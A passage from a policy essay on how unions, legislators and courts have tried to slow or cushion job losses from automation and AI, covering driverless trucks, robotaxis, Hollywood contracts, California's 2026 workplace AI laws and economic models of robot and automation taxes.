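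In 2025 the unions' allies tried a narrower bill, AB 33, which covered only deliveries of goods to homes and businesses. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's office (2025) presented her bill as a measure to keep streets safe and protect workers' livelihoods. Both reasons also appear in the text, reproduced by LegiPlex, which states that driverless delivery "threatens the livelihoods of thousands of Californians". The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7. It stalled in the Senate, where a member had it moved to the inactive file that September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33*.

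The DMV then ended the prohibition in April 2026 with new rules that allow the testing and eventual commercial use of heavy self-driving vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A manufacturer must first test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 500,000 miles in each phase, according to Trucking Dive. Twenty trucks that each covered 500 miles a day would finish both phases in 100 days, so the mileage alone would not necessarily delay a well-funded company for long. In August, Kodiak became the first company to receive a test permit (Herger, *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*, 2026).

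The same month, the California branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sued the state and asked the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules. According to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), the union argues that the government adopted the rules improperly and that they are "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) criticises the lawsuit from a free-market position and notes that the union once adapted to new technology. The Teamsters are named after the men who drove teams of horses, but the motor trucks that replaced the horses still needed drivers.

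### Robotaxis and the people who watch them

Robotaxis already carry passengers commercially in California without a driver, so unions there have sought rules for the staff who assist the cars remotely. The service workers' union SEIU California sponsored SB 1246. The March 2026 version, given in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), would have required remote staff to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence, with at least one on duty for every three robotaxis. Waymo, the largest operator, used remote staff in other American states and the Philippines.

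If a company ran 900 robotaxis around the clock, the one-to-three ratio would require 300 remote workers on duty at all times, or 1,260 people working 40 hours a week. Ordinary taxis would need 3,780 drivers to provide the same service, so the rule would have preserved a third of the working hours, but in a different job. With one remote worker for every 30 cars, the company would need 126 people.

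There was also a serious safety argument for the bill. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 1,500 driverless cars stopped, some blocked emergency vehicles, and emergency staff waited up to 53 minutes on the phone, according to the union. Companies replied that some of the bill's requirements were impossible to meet, such as having a technician at any accident within ten minutes.

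Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as setting emergency-response requirements. From 2028 companies must provide stronger operator support, and local governments can fine them up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). These duties may create some jobs, but they do not require a driver in the car.

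Drivers have had more success where robotaxis have not yet arrived, since opponents there need only keep existing laws in place. New York law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety specialist in every self-driving vehicle.

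### Hollywood's contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors won limits on AI by striking in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118. Both unions were also fighting over pay from streaming services, so the AI rules do not account for the whole cost of the strikes.

The writers' contract did not ban AI, but studios could not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they handed over was AI-generated. The main purpose was to protect pay. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the first rule, it could generate a bad draft with AI and pay a writer $40,000 to rewrite it. Under the contract, the AI draft did not count, so the writer was still due the full $100,000.

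A separate clause set minimum numbers of writers. Once a studio had ordered a series, it generally had to employ at least three writers for six or fewer episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more, unless one person wrote the whole series. This came closer to a make-work rule than the AI clauses did. Railroad crew rules don't protect jobs when fewer trains run, and this clause likewise didn't protect writers' jobs when studios ordered fewer series after the strikes.

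Producers needed an actor's consent to use a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the actor's face, body or voice, and had to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the replica came from the actor's work on the production, the producer paid the actor for the days of work it saved. This removed much of the saving in wages, although producers could still save on sets and travel.

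The contract also forbade producers to count digital replicas toward the daily minimum of extras hired on union terms, which was 85 for a feature film. Once they had met the minimum, they could add digital extras, such as a stadium crowd. Producers who wanted to use an entirely artificial performer in place of a human had to notify the union and bargain with it, but the union had no veto. These contracts expired in May and June 2026, so both unions had to renegotiate the terms.

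### Call centres

Call-centre workers face competition from cheaper workers abroad and from software. In 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced a bill that dealt with both. A company would have to give the government 120 days' notice before moving a call centre overseas, and would then go on a public list that barred it from federal grants and loans for up to five years. Callers would have the right to know where the person answering was, or that they were talking to AI, and to ask for a human in the United States.

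Restricting only the overseas centres might speed up automation. Suppose a call costs $6 with an American agent, $3 with AI and $2 with an agent abroad, so companies send calls abroad. If the penalties add $2 to the overseas price, AI becomes the cheapest choice and no American gains a job. The bill's right to a human agent addresses this, but it protects jobs only to the extent that callers ask for one. The bill is also much milder towards AI than towards foreign workers, which fits the survey evidence that Americans object more to losing work abroad than to losing it to machines.

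Legislators have gone further in public employment, where they are in effect the employer. A New York law of December 2024 bars state agencies from using automated decision systems in ways that displace their employees. An Illinois law of 2025 requires a qualified person to teach community-college courses and forbids colleges to use AI as the only source of instruction. Both laws come close to make-work, and taxpayers bear any cost.

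### Dismissal in China and robots at Hyundai

China's government promotes AI, but the country's labour law makes it expensive to dismiss someone because of AI. An employer may end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Employers have argued that switching to AI is such a change.

An arbitration panel in Beijing ruled that a company could not treat automation as an outside event beyond its control, because the company had chosen to automate. The case concerned a man who had collected map data by hand, and the city's labour authorities published the decision as a model case in December 2025. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about a worker who had checked the output of AI models. His employer had offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and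 dismissed him when he refused.

Companies may still replace people under these decisions. Lawful severance is generally a month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is double that, so a worker with ten years' service would receive 20 months' pay instead of ten. An employer can avoid the doubled payment by offering a reasonable alternative job, negotiating a departure or waiting for people to leave. The rulings help existing staff, but young people may find that the company no longer hires for the work.

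Hyundai's South Korean union has demanded a veto over humanoid robots. In January 2026 the company displayed Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and planned to put such robots to work at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028. The union responded that none would enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. Such a veto could lead to a ban or to a buyout like the one on the Pacific docks. But Hyundai plans to start in the United States, where the union has no vote, so its members could lose work to the Georgia factory even if no robots enter Korean ones.

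### Professional licences

The law already reserves some of the work of lawyers, doctors and therapists for licensed people, which can block an AI product entirely. In 2023 the company DoNotPay abandoned a plan to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court after state bar officials threatened its founder with prosecution. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, though licensed therapists may use the software for administrative tasks.

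A licence protects the need for a professional's approval more securely than it protects their hours of work. If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and three to check and correct one drafted by AI, the client still needs the lawyer, but for seven fewer hours. Three lawyers can then do the work of ten, so fewer are needed unless lower prices bring in many more clients. Junior lawyers are especially exposed because they do much of the drafting.

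A California law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a release from the governor's office. Its effect on jobs will depend on how courts and the state bar treat a lawyer who heavily edits an AI draft. Other laws in the package ensure that doctors can use their own judgement when software advises on a patient's care, but a hospital could still employ fewer doctors.

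Licensing is the most durable protection any group has, and it mostly covers people who are better paid than truck drivers or call-centre staff. It also raises prices for buyers, and a person who cannot afford a lawyer may be better off with imperfect software than with nothing. The argument for requiring a human is strongest where clients cannot judge the quality of the work and mistakes do lasting harm.

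### California's laws of 30 September 2026

Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work that day. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the union federation sponsored the two most important, SB 947 and SB 951, and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and penalties. Neither law requires employers to retain workers. The other two restrict surveillance in bathrooms and systems that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.

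SB 947 follows a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools, according to HR Dive. The new law, which applies from 1 July 2027, deals mainly with discipline and dismissal. An employer's duties when it disciplines or dismisses someone depend on how much it relied on an automated system, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The law also forbids employers to use automated systems to break employment or civil rights law, to infer protected characteristics such as race or religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it.

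If software ranks a warehouse worker last for productivity, her manager may not dismiss her on that ranking alone. If he relies mainly on it, a person must corroborate the decision with the data behind the ranking or with other evidence, such as her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the ranking or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. If the employer dismisses her, it must give her written notice, and she may ask for a description of the data about her. None of these duties applies if the ranking was a minor factor among several.

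The penalty is $500 for each violation. State officials and public prosecutors enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. An earlier version let workers sue for damages themselves, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), but legislators removed that right. The law does not stop a human manager from deciding to have software do all of a warehouse's work.

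An employer with 75 or more people at a site must already give 60 days' notice before dismissing at least 50 of them within 30 days, closing the site, or moving it 100 miles or more. SB 951 adds that if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must state how many jobs are being cut for that reason, which tasks the technology will take over, and what kind of technology it is (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on the usual date, 1 January 2027.

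The first version of SB 951 would have required 90 days' notice before displacing 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Displaced workers at firms with more than 100 staff would have had the first chance at other jobs with the employer, which was the provision closest to keeping people employed. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) traces how legislators dropped each of these provisions. In place of the hiring notice, the state must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by 2028.

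*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) covers the signings as largely a victory for unions, which is truer of the number of bills than of their contents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), argues that legislators lack reliable data on when AI contributes to layoffs. The notices will at least provide some, if employers are candid. New York added a question about AI to its layoff form in March 2025, and in almost a year none of the roughly 160 companies that filed notices blamed AI.

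### The evidence on AI and jobs

Layoff notices may also miss jobs lost to AI. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard University found in 2025 that American firms adopting generative AI, which produces text and images, came to employ fewer junior workers than other firms, mainly because they hired less. A company that replaces 200 people by leaving vacancies unfilled would give no notice under SB 951.

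Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to compare Americans of the same age in occupations that AI affects to different degrees. By August 2026 they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. Because they compared workers within the same firms, a bad year for particular companies is less likely to explain the gap. AI may not account for all of it, though, because software firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates.

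In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported that using AI chatbots had made no measurable difference to the pay or hours of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers, matched the answers to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data ended in 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

The studies are compatible, because an average over workers of all ages can hide losses among new entrants. Together they give more reason to worry about young people's first jobs than to expect mass layoffs. Crew rules, staffing minimums and severance pay mostly protect people who already have jobs. If AI is making a profession harder to enter, these protections may make employers even more reluctant to hire.

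### What legislators propose

Senator Bernie Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. His staff obtained the figure by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, so it deserves little weight as a forecast. He recommended a tax on robots and a 32-hour week, a milder version of the 30-hour week the Senate passed in 1933. In 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal halt to new AI data centres.

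Such proposals are unusual. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched in many languages for mentions of AI and automation and found 19,411 speeches, then used an AI model to identify the 5,317 that linked the subject to work. The model also recorded, without being given the speaker's party, whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what action the speaker proposed. Its judgements of which speeches were relevant matched a human coder's in 97.8% of a sample of 538 and 85.8% of a second, deliberately difficult sample.

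| Proposed response | Share of responses mentioned | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workers' rights, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, education in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours |

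The second row overstates the demand for limits on machines, because it groups a right to human review of a dismissal with an outright ban. SB 947 would count as restriction. The figures also measure what politicians said in debates, not the laws they passed.

Almost nobody talked about compensation, although most Americans in the survey experiments on plant closures preferred financial help to trade restrictions. Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg suggest that large, stable groups of people who have lost out to AI may not yet exist. AI and work is also still a minor subject, though its share of speeches rose from about one in 500 in 2023 to one in 175 in early 2026.

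The parties disagreed mainly over whether AI is good or bad for workers. Around nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat, and these parties mostly wanted to regulate it. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally but proposed enabling AI more often than restricting it. Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right, describing AI as an opportunity in at least 80% of speeches that took a clear view and as a threat in about a third.

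Radical right parties won more votes in European regions with more industrial robots, but they have not taken up the case against the machines that displaced workers. Chueri and Törnberg think these parties connect economic anxiety to their existing themes, such as national decline and immigration, and see AI as a matter of national strength. If so, a worker who votes for them because of automation is likely to get tariffs and faster automation. Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, after allowing for ideology, so some critics may soften once they take office.

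### Whether any rule has slowed adoption

California's prohibition on heavy self-driving trucks provides the best early evidence. The bills requiring human drivers never became law, but the state's refusal to issue permits, partly because of union objections, had a stronger effect. Carrier Atlas reports that many companies based in California had to test their largest trucks in states such as Texas because they had no clear way to test them in California. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, was operating in Texas in 2025, more than a year before Kodiak received California's first test permit.

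California's prohibition delayed driverless trucks in the state, probably by a few years, while development continued elsewhere. Texas's busy freight routes and permissive rules would have attracted some of the testing anyway, so California's policy does not explain the whole gap between the two states. The delay also does not show how many drivers kept their jobs because of the prohibition. Even in Texas, companies were running too few driverless trucks in 2025 to displace many people.

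A longer prohibition could have protected truck drivers better than the dockers' rules protected dockers. Ships could avoid those rules by moving from Tilbury to Felixstowe, but groceries for Los Angeles have to arrive by road. Companies could at most run driverless trucks to the state line and change to human drivers there. Californians would have paid for the protection through higher freight costs, as New Jersey motorists pay for pump attendants.

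Software is much harder to keep out. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, for privacy reasons unrelated to jobs. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Searches for ways around censorship rose at the same time, which suggests that many programmers had got around the block.

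## Economic arguments for slowing automation on purpose

Even where a government could keep a machine out, most economists would advise it to let the machine in and compensate the people who lose by it. In the invented stocking town, for example, the machine saved enough to compensate displaced knitters who moved to jobs paying $400 a week. The advice assumes that such payments are possible and that somebody makes them. In four recent models that assumption fails, and slowing automation to a limited extent does some good.

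### A tax office that sees only incomes

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, show that the standard advice against taxing robots or trade holds exactly if a government can pay or charge each person a fixed sum according to the kind of worker they are, or can tax every kind of work at its own rate. It can then share the gains without interfering with production, so the best tax on robots and the best tariff are both zero. In practice, tax authorities know what people earn but not why, so everyone with the same income faces the same tax.

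Suppose a technician earns $50 an hour and an assembly worker $20. The government wants to help assembly workers, who earn $800 in a 40-hour week, but a technician can earn $800 in 16 hours and collect the same help. If a tax on robots changes their hourly pay to $48 and $21, the assembly worker earns $840 a week and the technician must work 17.5 hours to match it. Technicians then have less reason to cut their hours to qualify, so the government can give assembly workers more help. A small robot tax also causes little waste, because the waste grows roughly with the square of the tax rate.

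Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derive one formula for robots and imports alike. In simplified form, the best tax is:

income tax rate × (all wages ÷ spending on the machines) × response of working hours to pay × widening of the pay gap

The last term is the percentage by which the gap widens when the country uses 1% more of the machines. With a 30% income tax, wages 100 times the spending on machines, a response of one-third and a widening of 0.2%, the best tax is 0.3 × 100 × 1/3 × 0.002, or 2%. The income tax rate appears in the formula because, when the gap widens, the government would have to tax extra earnings more steeply to restore everyone's living standard, and people would then work less and pay less tax. The robot tax charges the machine's buyer for that lost revenue.

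The full formula gives a best tax on robots of 4.3%, or between 3.8% and 6.4% under other assumptions. This is based on estimates of how industrial robots changed American wages between 1990 and 2007. The best tax on Chinese imports is 0.07%. Imports and robots had widened the pay gap by similar amounts, but Americans spent about nine times as much on the imports, so each dollar spent on them widened the gap less. The rest of the difference between the two taxes comes from robots and imports affecting different parts of the pay scale.

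*Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), published by the university where both economists work, gives a lower range of 1 to 3.7% for a robot tax. *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (MIT IDE, 2019) had already reported that range for an early draft. Werning told Dizikes that supporters of a steep robot tax were "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The gap between theory and practice is much wider for tariffs, since the average American tariff is now around 10%. But the formula covers only the effect on pay and leaves out national security and bargaining.

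The taxes are small partly because the income tax does most of the redistribution. In an illustration where the government could not change its income tax, the best policy on machines ranged from an 11% subsidy to a 126% tax, depending on how much the government cared about the poorest. Even then, the benefit was tiny compared with that of reforming the income tax. Costinot and Werning also found, in a simplified economy, that the best tax falls as machines improve, even while inequality rises. The estimates come from factory robots, and AI may affect different people. If AI mainly cut the pay of lawyers and programmers, and so reduced inequality, the same formula would give a subsidy.

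### A tax that ends when a generation retires

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) also assumes a tax office that sees only incomes, but it adds career choice. People in the model choose routine or non-routine work before they start and can never switch. Helping routine workers therefore makes routine work more attractive to young people who would do better to learn something else. Older workers have already chosen, so the government can help them without this side effect.

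In the 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to zero because everyone who chose a career before 2018 has retired. If robot prices fall as quickly as computer prices once did, the rates for the three decades are 5.7%, 0.2% and zero. Cheaper robots make the tax more wasteful, and routine workers work so few hours that there is little pay left to protect.

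The robot tax benefits society as much as a 0.21% rise in consumption would. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2%, and non-routine workers of the same generations lose about as much, so the tax is mostly a transfer. In the model used by Rebelo and colleagues, automation raises total tax revenue, so they reject Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay.

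Ending the robot tax on schedule may be the hardest part of the policy. In 2048 another generation of older workers will be unable to retrain, and the government will have the same reason to tax robots for their sake. The model assumes that the government will still keep its original promise to end the tax. New Jersey's 1949 gasoline law suggests that a protective measure can last long after the people it first protected are gone.

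### Workers who cannot borrow

Both of those arguments depend on the government wanting to reduce inequality. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) give a reason to slow automation that holds even if the government does not want this.

Suppose a machine replaces a machinist, and her pay falls from $50,000 to $20,000 for two years while she retrains, then rises to $42,000. She could spread the loss over many years by borrowing against her future pay, but few banks will lend on that basis, so she has to cut her spending drastically. An extra $1,000 during those two years may be worth more to her than $1,500 five years later. The firm that buys the machine uses the market interest rate, at which $1,000 now might equal $1,200 in five years. It therefore gives too little weight to the harm she suffers early on, and it automates too fast.

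Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi fitted a detailed version of this model to the American economy. Without intervention, half of the automation happens within 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, leaving society as a whole with a gain of 0.20%.

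Compensation could do as much for displaced workers as slowing automation, but it would take a wage supplement worth about $20,000 per worker. Beraja and Zorzi say the total would be orders of magnitude larger than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports.

Beraja and Zorzi's argument for taxing automation holds only if workers are slow to change jobs and cannot borrow freely. They note that AI systems that handle language tend to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. The argument therefore applies better to cashiers and drivers than to lawyers.

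### The AI layoff trap

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would keep cutting jobs if the workers they lay off are also their customers.

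A firm that automates keeps the whole saving from its layoffs but bears only part of the resulting fall in spending. Suppose seven identical firms pay $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Workers spend half their pay on the goods these firms make, and a displaced worker recovers 30% of lost pay from a new job or benefits. Each automated task then reduces the firms' combined sales by $35 (0.5 × 0.7 × $100). The firm that automates bears one-seventh of that, or $5, and its six rivals bear the other $30.

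Suppose also that AI is harder to fit into each further task, at a cost that rises steadily from nothing for the first to $100 for the last. Before that cost, a single firm gains $65 from each task, which is $70 less its $5 share of the $35 loss, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. Averaged over all tasks, automating 65% raises their profits by about $1.60 a task, while stopping at 35% would raise them by about $6.10. Both owners and workers are worse off than if the firms had stopped at 35%. With a very large number of firms, the rate is 70%, twice the best rate.

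No firm gains by holding back on its own, and an agreement among firms would fail because each could profit by breaking it. A tax of $30 a task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals, makes each firm stop automating at 35%. In the model, a basic income or a tax on profits would not change the decision, because neither affects what a firm gains by automating the next task. Retraining, severance pay and giving workers shares would narrow the gap between 65% and 35%.

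Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can close the gap. This depends on displaced workers never recovering all of their lost income. If they recovered it in full, the gap would vanish without a tax. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that past displacement has usually left workers with large and lasting losses.

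The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' goods and that wages do not fall as people lose their jobs. The paper relaxes both assumptions and finds that the gap generally shrinks but survives. Its treatment of everything outside the industry is harder to defend. The paper argues that a model with one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. But owners also spend or invest their profits somewhere, which creates work that the model omits. The model also measures gains in dollars, so it misses part of the benefit when better AI makes goods cheaper.

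Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, since cheaper technology normally raises profits. They acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show, and they describe a weakness in the economy rather than a present crisis.

### Four instruments in one invented case

Suppose a country's factories employ 1,000 people at $50,000 a year to make 8 million door locks. Buyers import another 2 million at $20 each, and this import price sets the market price. New machines can replace 600 of the workers for $20,000 a year per job, saving the owners $18 million a year. Other employers can hire only 100 of the displaced workers at the start of each year, and they pay $40,000 a year.

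If the factories install all the machines at once, 500 people are out of work in the first year, 400 in the second, and nobody by the sixth. Each year, for every person who has found new work, the country gains $40,000 of other goods or services and spends $20,000 on a machine. For every person still out of work, it spends $20,000 on a machine to do what that person could have done. These gains and losses cancel out over the first five years, and from the sixth year the country gains $12 million a year.

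The government could respond in four ways:

- **Temporary tax:** the factories pay more than $30,000 a year for each job replaced beyond an allowance, which starts at 100 jobs and grows by 100 a year. The tax lapses in the sixth year.
- **Buyout:** the owners pay a fixed $75 million into a fund that covers idle workers' wages, much as the Pacific dock employers paid for the right to mechanise. They may then install every machine at once.
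- **Tariff:** a tax of $2 a lock leads the factories to replace all the imports, which keeps 100 of the 600 jobs.
- **Permanent staffing rule:** the factories must always employ 1,000 people, so the machines save nothing and nobody buys them.

| Instrument | Who pays in the first five years | Country's gain over those years, against no policy | Loss each year afterwards | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
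| Temporary tax | Owners, $45 million in delayed savings | $30 million | None | On a fixed date |
| Buyout | Owners, $75 million | None | None | When the last worker finds a job |
| Tariff | Buyers, $100 million | $15 million | $1 million | When the government repeals it |
| Staffing rule | Owners, $90 million in lost savings | None | $12 million | When the government repeals it |

The tax and the buyout give the workers the same $75 million, but under the tax they make locks in return. The tariff costs buyers $200,000 a year for each job, and most of that is extra profit for the factories. It still helps the country at first, because the 100 workers would otherwise be idle. For the first five years, the staffing rule does no worse than having no policy, but after that it costs more each year than the tariff wastes in ten years. The railroad firemen's terms avoided much of that cost by ending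 the jobs as the men left.

The ranking depends on how quickly displaced people find work. If all 600 could start new jobs at $40,000 immediately, the temporary tax would cost the country $30 million in delayed gains, while a buyout would waste nothing. Officials setting the allowance would have to guess the pace in advance, unless they made each factory pay displaced workers their full wages until they found jobs. A factory would not pay $50,000 to save $30,000, so it would wait to automate until other work was available. Beraja and Zorzi mention compulsory severance pay as an alternative to their tax.

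A tax also requires officials to decide what counts as automation. Nevada taxes transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva considered a tax on automated checkouts. Vehicles and checkouts are easy to count, but software that does part of many people's jobs is harder. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of what firms buy. They also warn that a country acting alone might drive the automation abroad.
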